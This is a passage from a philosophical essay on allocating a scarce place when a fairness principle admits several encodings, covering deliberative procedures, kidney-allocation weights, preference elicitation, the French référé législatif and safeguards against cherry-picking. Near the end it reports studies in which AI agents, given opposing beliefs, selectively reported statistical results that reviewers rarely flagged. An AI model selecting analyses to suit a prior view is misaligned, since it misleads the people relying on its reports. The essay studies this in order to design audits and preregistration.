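The philosopher Norman Daniels made the best-known argument for settling such questions by deliberation. In *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000), he recalls that several countries with universal health care first set up national commissions to state principles for setting priorities. Critics found the principles too general and unclear to use. Daniels thinks people in a pluralist society will reasonably disagree about such principles, for example about how much extra priority the worst off should have, but can more easily agree on a fair way to decide.

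One conflict that Daniels treats as typical is almost the same as the one in our example. According to Badano's (2017) reconstruction in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, Daniels bases the case for health care on protecting people's opportunities, but theories of opportunity are too abstract to determine how much priority the sickest should get when helping others would produce more health. Many answers look equally just under such theories. Daniels also thinks the people who lose out in rationing are owed a justification because, as he points out in *Rationing fairly* (1996), they have plausible claims to have their needs met, as the winners do.

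Daniels and James Sabin proposed the procedure in a 1997 article, according to *Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework*. They called it *accountability for reasonableness*, and it has four conditions:

- Publicity: the decision-makers publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people can accept as relevant to meeting needs fairly with limited resources.
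- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it in the light of new arguments.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

For our programme, publicity means telling B where the bar is and why. Relevance rules out giving C the place because C's brother works there. Under the appeals condition, B could argue that the group misjudged what a place does for people like her, and if she succeeded, the new bar would apply to later applicants too. Daniels expects a body of reasoning to build up this way as real cases arise, which suits a principle written without cases like B's in mind.

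Relevance, however, does little to help the group choose between the encodings. Need and benefit are both relevant, and Low bar, Average and High bar had to pass a similar test of reasons to enter the admissible set, so fair-minded people would probably accept all three as relevant. After a fair discussion, the group still has to choose one, and the four conditions don't determine which.

### Whether a fair process makes the result fair

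Annette Rid pressed this point in *Justice and procedure* (2009), which questions how accountability for reasonableness makes a decision fair and not just legitimate. A decision is legitimate if the right people made it in the right way, so that those who disagree have reason to go along with it, but it can still be unfair. In *Who decides who goes first?* (2025), Battisti and Mannelli name Rid among several critics of the relevance condition, who object that it is hard to tell which reasons count as relevant.

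Daniels relies on what Rawls called pure procedural justice, where there is no standard for a fair result apart from the procedure. In Rawls's example of gambling, any distribution of winnings is fair if the bets are fair and nobody cheats. A criminal trial is different because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a jury that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person.

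Which of these a referral resembles depends on why the encodings disagree. If the founders all had a settled view about applicants like B, a panel that meets to say what the principle requires is like a jury, and can get the answer wrong even if it deliberates fairly. If the principle is underdetermined, there is no earlier answer for the panel to get wrong, and its decision can settle what the principle left open.

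Even then, the procedure can't make every result fair. A panel that gave the second place to E would contradict a ranking that every encoding supports, and good minutes and an appeals process wouldn't make that choice fair. This suggests a more modest claim than Daniels's. A fair process can justify a choice between B, C and D because independent tests have already excluded the choices that would clearly be wrong.

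Badano instead objects that the procedure lets decision-makers settle conflicts by intuition. If many criteria are relevant and there is no explicit rule for weighing them, decision-makers have to go by what seems right. They can't fully explain such judgements to others, so habit and vested interests can influence the judgements unnoticed.

Badano illustrates the pressure with Herceptin, a breast cancer drug. In 2005, newspapers and patient groups in Britain campaigned for the health service to fund it for early-stage cancer, before European regulators had received the information they needed to judge its safety for that use. One local health authority declined to fund the drug before it was licensed for that use, but reversed its decision after the health secretary met its staff.

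Supporters of Daniels can reply that publicity limits this, since no official would publish "the minister wanted it" as a reason. Badano agrees that publicity makes accountability for reasonableness better than rationing in secret. But an official who has given in to a lobby can still publish an acceptable reason, such as that severity outweighed cost in this case, and nobody can show that the official didn't believe it.

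Referring the choice of encoding to a panel gives some protection against favouritism that a case-by-case committee lacks, because the panel has to state a general bar or weight, which the programme then applies to everyone. Someone who wants a place for B has to accept the same bar for later applicants, including those who would displace people they care about. A lobby can still press for a bar that suits its members.

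Badano would replace relevance with a stricter condition, *full acceptability*, under which decision-makers look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. Because somebody always loses, they compare the potential recipients in pairs to see who has the stronger complaint about being refused. They then choose the arrangement most acceptable to the person who likes it least. This stops small benefits to many people from automatically outweighing a large benefit to one person.

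Badano's account wouldn't settle our case. B, C and D are single people competing for a single place, so there is no group whose claims could outweigh an individual's. The strength of a person's claim depends partly on how much she would benefit, and presumably also on how badly off she is. To compare B's complaint with D's, the panel would need to know how much weight to give each factor, which is what the encodings disagree about. Badano accepts that intuitions will still play some part and aims only to reduce that part.

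### When a group has to supply the number

Groups can agree on a principle that leaves something unspecified and then specify it, at least in the laboratory. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992) describes experiments in which small groups, typically of five students, discussed how to distribute income without knowing which income class they would be in. They could choose to maximise the lowest income, to maximise the average, or to maximise the average subject to either a guaranteed minimum or a limit on the difference between the highest and lowest incomes. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters used their principle to select a distribution, randomly assigned each person to an income class within it, and paid them accordingly.

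More than three-quarters of the groups chose to maximise the average income with a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income, the option closest to Rawls's difference principle. Groups that chose a guaranteed minimum also had to name an amount in dollars, because the principle isn't a complete rule without one.

The amount of a guaranteed minimum income can matter as much as the principle, because groups that all endorse a minimum can end up with different distributions. Suppose three distributions have average incomes of $22,000, $21,000 and $18,000, and lowest incomes of $12,000, $14,000 and $15,000 respectively. If each group chooses the distribution with the highest average that meets its minimum, a minimum of $12,000 selects the first, $14,000 the second and $15,000 the third.

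In these experiments, strangers settled on both a principle and a figure in a single session, which is encouraging evidence that people can resolve such questions by deliberating. The experiments provide less evidence about whether another group would have settled on the same figure. The participants were also choosing for themselves without knowing how they would fare, which gave them a reason to agree. A real panel may lack that reason.

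### Setting the weights for kidneys

The United States has been trying to set weights of this kind for kidney transplants. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the transplant system, currently sorts patients into ranked classes. Under a proposed replacement, *continuous distribution*, each patient would have one score. Minutes from OPTN (2025) list ten attributes, grouped under medical urgency, survival after the transplant, the patient's biology, patient access and efficient organ placement. Each attribute has a rating scale and a weight. A patient rated 0.5 on an attribute with a weight of 20 would get 10 points for it. The patient's position would depend on their total points, after some adjustments for the donor's characteristics.

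The kidney and pancreas committees formed a joint workgroup in 2020 (OPTN, 2022) and sought public input on the design, as OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* describes. In early 2022, members of the public compared pairs of attributes and indicated which mattered more. Their answers informed the committees but didn't fix the weights. Instead, the kidney committee set a goal for each attribute, such as keeping a high priority for patients who had donated an organ. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned these goals into objectives and constraints for a computer model, which searched for weights that met them.

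This produced a first set of candidate policies in January 2023 and a revised set that October. In between, the network's board asked the committee to concentrate on unused donated kidneys and kidneys given to patients out of the official order. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) presented the modelling goals and the latest weights for public comment. By June 2025 the MIT team had simulated 50,000 versions of continuous distribution and found many that might reduce the number of unused kidneys. The committee's aims therefore still left many policies to choose from, and it had not yet picked a final one.

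It then lost the chance to do so, at least for a time, because the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, paused all new work on continuous distribution from 1 July 2025 until the network had dealt with out-of-order allocation. At the July meeting, one committee member objected that the two could proceed together (OPTN, 2025). The following April, parts of the out-of-order work were still in development or on hold (OPTN, 2026). In its summary of public meetings in April and May, HRSA (2026) wrote that broader committee work should resume once the agency had awarded a support contract, but gave no date. At that point, six years after the workgroup began, the kidney score had no final weights.

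The delay shows how the question can change after it is referred to a committee. The committee's chair recalled that the original aim was to convert the existing rules into a points system, and that this later grew to include improving them. The question was then what the whole system should achieve, rather than just how much each attribute should count. The delay doesn't show that people can't agree on weights, since the agency stopped the work before the committee had reached a decision.

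Another risk is that someone will override the result of deliberation. Lungs, which already have a points system, are an example. At the June 2025 meeting, HRSA's representative told the kidney committee that choices about matching kidneys to patients weren't the agency's to make and needed input from experts, patients and families. In November the network's board changed the lung rules by emergency action after an HRSA directive about inequities in allocation, according to minutes from OPTN (2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained in a letter that this happened without patient engagement and against the lung committee's unanimous opposition. The agency may have been right about the inequities, but people have less reason to spend years deliberating about weights if someone else can quickly replace their answer.

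### How to ask

The usual way to learn people's weights is to show them pairs of cases and ask which should come first. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) identifies two ways this can go wrong.

People may care about what a rule does across many cases. Suppose a rule has to assign two equally valuable goods, one after the other, to Ann or Bob. An egalitarian wants each of them to get one, so she can't say who should get the first good until she knows who will get the second. If Bob will, she favours Ann, and if Ann will, she favours Bob. These considerations cancel out, so you can't detect her egalitarianism from her answers to questions about single goods.

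A weaker preference can then determine the answers. Suppose the egalitarian gives 90% of the weight to equality and 10% to favouring her own family, and that Ann is her sister. She would score a rule that gives each person one good at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and a rule that gives Ann both at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. But when she is asked who should get a single good, only the family preference affects her choice, so she answers "Ann" each time. Software that learns from those answers would recommend giving Ann everything. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out perfectly in this way, no number of such questions can reveal its weight.

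People in our programme might hold this kind of view, accepting D over B in any one month but objecting if people like B lost every month of the year. To find out, the programme would have to show them a year's applicants and the full list of people each encoding would select. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using those priorities to interpret the comparisons. They leave open how to turn a priority stated in words into a formula, and note that there is often more than one reasonable way to do so.

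The other problem is that people who can't decide have to pick something. Flanigan and Si re-examined interviews in which 20 people talked through choices between kidney patients. Eighteen of them showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that a choice was hard. Flanigan and Si then simulated people with known weights on five features to see the effect of forcing an answer. The simulated people resolved their indecision by tossing a coin, following their most important feature, or favouring the candidate most like themselves.

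The software's estimates of the weights were then off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. This hardly mattered for typical choices, where the recommended candidate was worth at most 2.6% less, relative to the range between the best and worst candidates. In the worst case, the loss was 17% to 39% of the largest range, and the bias towards similar candidates did the most damage.

Letting people say they were undecided usually made learning faster too. At a moderate level of indecision, the software needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2. With forced answers, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the software assumed. Discarding the undecided answers was worse, at 0.34. Allowing people to distinguish "both matter too much to choose" from "neither matters" made almost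 no difference.

For example, if the score is a weighted average, B and C tie when need has a weight of 0.6. Someone who prefers B probably gives need a weight between 0.6 and 1. Someone who can't choose between them probably gives it a weight close to 0.6, which is a much narrower range.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that their simulated people report indecision accurately, whereas real people might claim to be undecided to avoid the effort of deciding. The software also chose the most informative questions it could, and the gains might be smaller with a fixed questionnaire. Forcing people to answer worked better when indecision was most widespread, but only under the doubtful assumption that people who can't decide still answer without bias. A volunteer could realistically answer twenty-five questions, so the result is promising, but it needs testing on people.

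The answers can be useful even if they leave more than one encoding. Simson and colleagues (2025) developed a way for the public to give input on decisions in building a machine-learning system, and tried it on a citizen-science platform. They used the input to narrow down the many defensible versions of the system. Our programme could likewise let the public remove encodings and then apply a robust criterion to the rest, as in the example of the single question about B.

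### Who answers, and what they know

The people a fairness principle belongs to may be easy to find if they are a charity's founders, but much harder to find if they are "the public". Experts often stand in for the public. When Ontario set priorities for reducing surgical waiting times, it involved many groups but not the public. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* concludes that there was therefore no way to know whether the experts had identified the same reasons the public would have, or applied them in the same way.

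Battisti and Mannelli argue that a political representative, advised by experts, should set the criteria for choosing between patients, and that doctors should apply them. They reject leaving the criteria to the patient's own doctor, who might decide on personal values and treat similar patients differently, or to a team of doctors, who lack the expertise to justify value judgements. They prefer a political representative to a wider team of experts because people disagree about these values, sometimes only about how to apply principles they share, and democracy exists to settle such disagreements.

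This seems right for a national health service, whose rules bind people who never accepted any particular principle, but it is less convincing for our programme, where a known group accepted a particular sentence. An elected official might have good authority to choose a bar, but wouldn't know better than that group what "little good" meant. If the group is too large to meet, the programme could choose some members at random, as courts do with juries, and pay them for their time so that participation isn't limited to people with hours to spare.

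A few lay members may have little influence even when they attend. Daniels mentions a study of two committees on new medical technologies, in which three lay members of the cancer committee functioned more effectively than the single lay member of the cardiac committee. Two committees are too few to show that the number of lay members explains the difference, but a lone lay member among specialists could plausibly find it hard to speak up.

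Panels may also answer differently if they can see who will win. A member who knows that D is a neighbour may come to believe that a benefit of 3 is very little because that answer helps D. The programme can reduce this bias by asking about invented, unnamed applicants and a range of benefits, say from 1 to 6, so that nobody can tell which answer decides a live case. Asking before applications open would be better still. But some disagreements appear only when a real applicant presents a case nobody had imagined, and by then the panel may know her.

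The panel may not agree. If half of it says that 3 counts as little good and half says it doesn't, a vote can still set a threshold. The programme should then record the threshold as a decision that the panel had authority to make, not as a discovery about what the principle had always meant. A language model could probably find a wording that everyone accepted, but, as He and colleagues' automatic revisions showed, that wording may require something different from the original.

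### The référé législatif

France tried referral on a national scale after its revolution. The revolutionaries distrusted judges, who had often obstructed reform under the monarchy, and wanted them to apply the law without adding to it. A law of August 1790 established the *référé législatif*, which required courts to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary to interpret a law or make a new one. A second law that year made referral compulsory if the new high court had quashed two judgments in a case and a third court still ruled the same way.

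The reasoning was the same as in our programme. The legislature had written the words, so it should say what they meant. In practice, courts sent back cases that they could have decided, and the parties had to wait. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the drafters of the Civil Code, argued in 1801 that the practice also drew legislators into live disputes between individuals, where they were as easy to mislead as judges. Under the Civil Code of 1804, a judge who refused to decide because the law was silent, obscure or insufficient could be prosecuted for denying justice. Compulsory reference lasted longer. The government took over the interpreting in 1807, and reforms in 1828 and 1837 ended the practice. The 1837 reform gave the high court the last word on points of law.

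Our programme could avoid some of these problems. French courts could refer any doubt, but the programme would refer a question only if admissible encodings disagreed about who gets a place, which may be rare. It could collect these questions and put them to a panel twice a year. It could also ask the panel for a general bar instead of a verdict on B, so that the panel wouldn't be judging her personally.

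Another difficulty, which is harder to avoid, is that a legislature's membership changes. The members who received a question might not be the ones who had voted for the law. They could say what they wanted the words to mean, but not necessarily what their predecessors had meant. The same will be true of a charity whose founders have retired. Its current members can still adopt a bar, but they would be making a new decision.

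### What to do in the meantime

A referral doesn't settle what to do before the answer arrives. Somebody has to act in the meantime, just as the Civil Code requires a judge to decide anyway. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 die each day because there are too few, according to NPR's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026). Kidneys continued to go to patients under the existing rules while the rewriting of those rules was paused, so the pause didn't cause those deaths. If the network had stopped allocating kidneys until it agreed on weights, people would have died because of the delay.

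If the programme can't hold the second place open until the panel meets, it needs an interim rule. Keeping the existing rule is easiest, and hospitals and patients already know how to use the system. But it gives those who do well under that rule a reason to prolong the discussion. If the interim rule were High bar, its supporters could keep their preferred result just by asking for another meeting.

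Giving the place to D has a similar drawback, because D is also High bar's choice. The drawback probably doesn't matter much for one or two places, and D does tolerably well under every encoding. If the panel might take a year to decide, a lottery across encodings seems fairer, since people like B and C would otherwise lose every contested place while they waited for an answer that might favour them. A lottery would also give supporters of each encoding a reason to want a decision, though a group that expected to lose the argument might prefer to keep its one-third chance.

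The programme should announce any interim rule before it knows who has applied, label it as temporary and set a date for the panel's answer. It should also decide in advance what to do for people who miss out on a place because of that rule. For example, D might get the place in March, and the panel might decide in June that a benefit of 3 is enough and that need as great as B's comes first. Taking the place away from D would be harsh, since D did nothing wrong and may have come to depend on it. The programme could instead offer B the next free place. That remedy works for a training course or a grant, but it may fail for a kidney transplant because a patient who needed the kidney in March could die before June.

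## Whether the choice of response brings the problem back

Every response so far leaves the allocator with something else to choose. An agreement rule needs a default for contested places, a robust criterion needs a scale, a lottery needs weights, and a referral needs a panel and an interim rule. The first three also need an admissible set. The lay principle supplies none of these, so a critic could argue that the responses only move the problem:

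1. Each response needs inputs that the lay principle doesn't supply.
2. Those inputs have several equally defensible versions.
3. Different versions sometimes give a place to different people.
4. An allocator shouldn't choose arbitrarily between equally defensible rules when the choice decides who gets a place.
5. So the allocator needs a further rule for choosing between the versions, and the first three premises apply to that rule too.

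If the argument is right, the allocator can't fill the second place without breaking the fourth premise at some level.

The first three premises look right. The place already moved from D to C when the unit for comparing scores changed from a place for A to a place for E. Rules that use only rankings avoid this problem, but they can disagree with each other. One such rule, the Borda count, gives an applicant a point for every rival that an encoding ranks below them and adds up the points from all the encodings. MacAskill suggested a weighted version for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that its results depend on how we count the options, and prefers a rule that compares options in pairs.

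With A already selected, the Borda and pairwise rules both choose D for the second place. Suppose two more people apply, each with a need of 5 and a benefit of 9.5. No encoding selects either of them, but Average ranks both below C and above D, so C wins under Borda with 12 points to D's 11. D still beats each rival under at least two of the three encodings, so the pairwise rule still selects D.

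### The same regress in moral philosophy

Someone unsure whether utilitarianism is right might look for a second rule about how to act when unsure, and then find that she is unsure about that rule too. Sepielli, in *Should You Look Before You Leap?*, points out that people rarely feel stuck this way, because they need rules only for their conscious doubts and soon reach a point where they have none.

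Sepielli doesn't think this justifies stopping. He imagines a doctor who isn't sure that a medicine is safe for your child. She might prescribe it despite her doubts, or she might drink some coffee, feel a rush of confidence and then prescribe it. The second case is no more reassuring than the first. An allocator who has merely stopped worrying about High bar is in a similar position to the doctor after her coffee.

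Sepielli still thinks higher-level rules are worth having. If you act on only one plausible rule, you give no weight to others that may be right, whereas a rule that combines them gives weight to each. You may have to pick the combining rule without being sure of it, but this is less reckless than picking one of the original rules that way. An allocator who arbitrarily picks worst regret over worst ratio has at least considered all three encodings, while one who arbitrarily picks High bar ignores Low bar and Average.

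In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney (2019) looks for a place where the regress can properly stop, and concludes that at least one norm must apply to people whether or not they believe it. If every norm applied only to people who are certain of it, or who have a higher norm for handling their doubts, then someone with doubts at every level would never be permitted to do anything, which Tarsney finds unacceptable. He compares this with Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts an argument's premises but won't accept its conclusion until Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows. The Tortoise then asks for another such premise, and so on. A common lesson drawn from the story is that we have to follow some rules of reasoning without adding them to the premises.

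Tarsney proposes the principle that our choices should fit our beliefs about what we have reason to do. He takes this to mean choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the averaging rule discussed earlier. He argues that doubts about the principle itself don't matter, because rationality is about responding to the things that matter, and being rational matters only as a means.

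He admits that uncertainty about scale could restart the regress, and tentatively suggests averaging over the possible scales too. This doesn't work well in our example, because the result depends on which scale we keep fixed. Suppose the allocator is 85% confident that one point under Average is worth ten points under the two bars, and 15% confident that it is worth one. C beats D if we keep the bars' scale fixed and average over the possible values of Average's points, but D beats C if we keep Average's scale fixed and average over the possible values of the bars' points.

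If all the rules shared a single scale, it would determine which calculation is right. Tarsney thinks moral theories probably share one, because they all describe how strong our reasons are. It is harder to believe that Low bar and Average do, since whoever specified them only needed numbers that rank people.

Robinson (2025) argues in *The AI-design regress* that designers of AI systems that make moral decisions face a similar regress if they try to avoid arbitrary choices. Robinson finds the existing ways of stopping the regress either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement.

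### Replies to the regress argument

The disagreement may shrink at higher levels. Our three encodings give the second place to three different people. But with the original five applicants and the scores as written, six rules for choosing all pick D: worst score, worst regret, worst ratio, the average score, the Borda count and majority votes between pairs. Even if Average's scores are out of 100, only two of the six rules switch to C, which leaves two candidates instead of three.

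Tarsney describes a theorem that guarantees eventual agreement under strong conditions. Each level must have finitely many rules, and each rule must give every option a number strictly between the lowest and highest numbers that option received at the level below. For example, an average with equal weights puts D ahead of C by 1.17 points, and one that gives Average half the weight puts D ahead by 0.75. Any third-level rule that averages these two results puts D ahead by an amount in between, so D stays ahead.

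However, full agreement may take infinitely many levels, and many reasonable rules don't meet the conditions. For example, majority voting produces no numbers, and a rule that follows the likeliest encoding repeats one of the numbers from the level below. Sepielli has suggested elsewhere that the set of possibly permissible options might at least never grow at higher levels. Tarsney replies that it could stop shrinking while several options remain, such as C and D.

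The agreement on D is also weaker support for D than it seems, because all six rules reward an applicant who does fairly well under several encodings, while a lottery doesn't. So D is the natural choice if the allocator wants a compromise, but this reply doesn't show that a compromise is better than a lottery.

Another reply rejects the fourth premise, on the grounds that a decision can be legitimate without being the only correct one. Robinson's *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes political solutions to moral disagreement, which aim at a fair compromise, from epistemic ones, which aim at moral truth. An arbitrary step is a serious problem for people seeking the truth, because it may lead them in the wrong direction, but it is less of a problem for people seeking a fair compromise. If a charity's board has the authority to choose between worst regret and worst ratio,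 its choice can bind everyone even though the other criterion was just as good.

People can also disagree about who has authority, which would bring the regress back. But a charity normally has a board long before anyone argues about Low bar, so people often accept the board's authority to decide even when they disagree about which criterion to use. This reply is much weaker where nobody's authority is accepted.

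A regress also matters only if it changes what the allocator does. The allocator can run the alternatives and stop when the results stop changing. This would probably settle nearly everything in many real cases, since plausible readings of a rule may give different results for very few people. It doesn't settle our second place, because B has no chance under a rule that selects D and one chance in three under the equal lottery.

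The fourth premise is therefore too strong. An allocator who refused to take any arbitrary step would leave the second place empty, which every encoding ranks below giving it to D. Someone has to take such a step, so it matters who takes it and what they know at the time.

### Choosing a rule after seeing who wins

A specifier who has seen the table of applicants can give the second place to B, C or D by choosing an encoding. Even if the programme has already fixed its three encodings, the specifier can still influence who wins by choosing the response. Someone who wants C to win can report Average out of 100 and use worst regret. Someone who wants D can use worst score. To help B, a specifier could get several more low bars admitted and then average the scores.

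*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with explanations of automated decisions. In its example, a lender tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned more and worked two more years. She would also have got it if she had identified as male. The lender claims to prefer explanations that change the fewest features, which would favour the second, but presents the first to hide the role of gender.

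Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best one by the provider's own criterion. But a provider can look at the explanations first and announce a criterion afterwards. In another of their examples, which compares two standard criteria, the explanation with the fewest changes to the applicant's data involves gender. If the provider instead measures the total distance between the original and changed data, an explanation that leaves gender out ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 against 1.044. Even auditors with full access to the procedure can find cherry-picking hard to detect, because ordinary variation between explanations often affects their measured quality more than cherry-picking does. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend constraining the procedure in advance over trying to detect manipulation later.

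### One model with 28 fairness scores

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) show how much room these choices can leave in *One Model Many Scores*. They used US census data to predict which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. They scored how unequally each model treated racial groups by comparing how often it correctly predicted coverage for people in each group who had it, and how often it wrongly predicted coverage for those who didn't. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, from 0 (perfectly equal) to 1 (as unequal as possible).

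They listed nine design choices, such as the type of model, whether to leave out race as a predictor, and where to put the cut-off between a yes and a no. They used a method called *multiverse analysis* to run every combination, which gave 61,440 versions. They scored each version in 28 ways, for a total of 1,720,320 scores, by varying three evaluation choices: whether to compare every racial group or only the majority with everyone else, whether to leave some groups out, and which part of the population to test on.

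With the evaluation held fixed, the scores still ranged from 0 to 1 and were only weakly related to accuracy. The most important choice was whether to balance the training and test data by race, by insurance coverage, by both or by neither. That choice alone accounted for 37.5% of the variation, the cut-off alone for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for 31.3%. One cut-off gave the least fair models when the data were balanced by coverage alone but, on average, the fairest under the other three options, so a developer couldn't sensibly judge it without considering how the data were balanced.

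Changing only the evaluation changed the score by at least 0.9 for 94.5% of the models. One model, chosen because its scores varied by a typical amount, scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another.

These ranges probably overstate how far equally defensible choices diverge. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage some of the options they tested, such as leaving minority groups out of the evaluation, and those would fail any reasonable test of admissibility. Some racial groups in the data are also tiny, so a few people may produce a huge gap. The study covers one prediction task, and the researchers don't claim the same choices matter most in other tasks.

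A developer can make a model appear fair by selectively publishing only the score of 0. Publishing all 28 scores lets readers see which choices produced that 0. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the complete results and warn against using the method to find the most flattering combination. Developers may not need to run every combination, since a random 1% of the design combinations identified the most important choices almost as well as the full set.

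AI agents have made this kind of search cheap. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that the cost of recruiting human participants used to limit how many versions a researcher could try, whereas another trial with an AI agent costs cents. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one.

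After the first round, agents with opposing beliefs had nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they explored, and diverged further when they chose what to report. Each analysis cost about $1.68. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and most of the human reviewers agreed there was none in 31 of a sample of 40. A reader who sees only the final report would therefore have little reason to suspect that its results had been selected.

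Other experiments have found smaller effects. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two agents to choose, among defensible approaches, the one whose result was closest to a given hypothesis. Their estimates hardly changed, though one agent became more likely to declare the hypothesis supported. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) concludes that a passive hint shifts results only modestly, while explicit or repeated encouragement can shift them substantially. Agents may not shift the results much on their own, but a specifier who wants C to win can keep asking for new encodings until one selects C.

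### Safeguards on the specifier

Probably the most useful safeguard is to fix the admissible set and the response before anyone knows who has applied, so that a specifier can't choose a rule to suit a particular person. The programme can prove that it hasn't changed the plan by publishing a cryptographic hash of it in advance. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the text. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations by language models, did this before collecting its main data and dated its one later amendment.

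A hash proves when someone fixed a plan, but not what they tried beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for research with language models, where anyone can run an analysis, revise it and only then register it. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that isn't available yet. The equivalent for our programme is to fix the rules before applications open. A specifier could still use last year's applicants to predict which kinds of people each rule would favour, so fixing the rules early protects individuals better than groups.

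Publishing the full table makes selection harder to hide. B would learn that Low bar selects her and could ask why the programme didn't use it. With only five applicants, removing names might not protect their privacy, so the programme might have to publish results for invented applicants and show the real table to an auditor. The table also omits any encoding that nobody submitted. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) argues that analysts should state their reasons for excluding a version, but accepts that others may object to them.

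An auditor could look for missing encodings by generating more of them. Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, the probability that a plausible analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one, and estimate it by having AI agents run many analyses. In their application to human teams' work on immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. Our programme could have agents write a hundred encodings and count how many select C. A very low count would be a reason to question the specifier who chose Average, but it wouldn't show that Average was wrong, and the count would depend on the agents and their instructions.

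The programme could also separate the people who write encodings from those who choose between them. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out such a protocol for auditing AI research agents. The protocol freezes the rule for selecting a final result before anyone sees the final scores, and a separate evaluator holds the private data. Every audit that begins uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it, so an auditor can't start again without using more of the allowance.

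In our programme, specifiers would never see the applicants, the board would choose a response without seeing whom it would select, and a third person would run that response once and log it. Nobody acting alone could then both write a rule and pick its winner. But specifiers could influence the result by submitting near-duplicate encodings or one that excludes a certain kind of applicant, and the people involved could collude. A small charity may not have enough staff to separate the roles.

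Recorded reasons give B something to challenge on appeal, and they stop the programme from changing its explanation later. But recording a reason doesn't show that it led to the decision. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, two agents found nearly the same negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views treated it as evidence of an effect. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and tried other models. Both reasons were reasonable, but each suited the agent's assigned belief. A reason for setting the bar at 3 is therefore more credible if the specifier wrote it down before seeing B's score.

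Keeping to earlier rulings prevents a specifier from using High bar against B in January and Low bar for a friend with the same scores in February. The programme has to keep to the rule rather than the result, because losing to A and D doesn't mean B should lose to E. It also has to decide which cases are alike. If it turned B away because a benefit of 3 was too little, it should turn away later applicants with a benefit of 3 or less, but the ruling doesn't settle what to do about an applicant with a 4.

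Precedent can also preserve a biased choice. If someone set the bar at 5 in January to help D, it will still exclude people in December. The programme could let a panel overturn an earlier ruling if it gives its reasons and the change applies only to future applicants.
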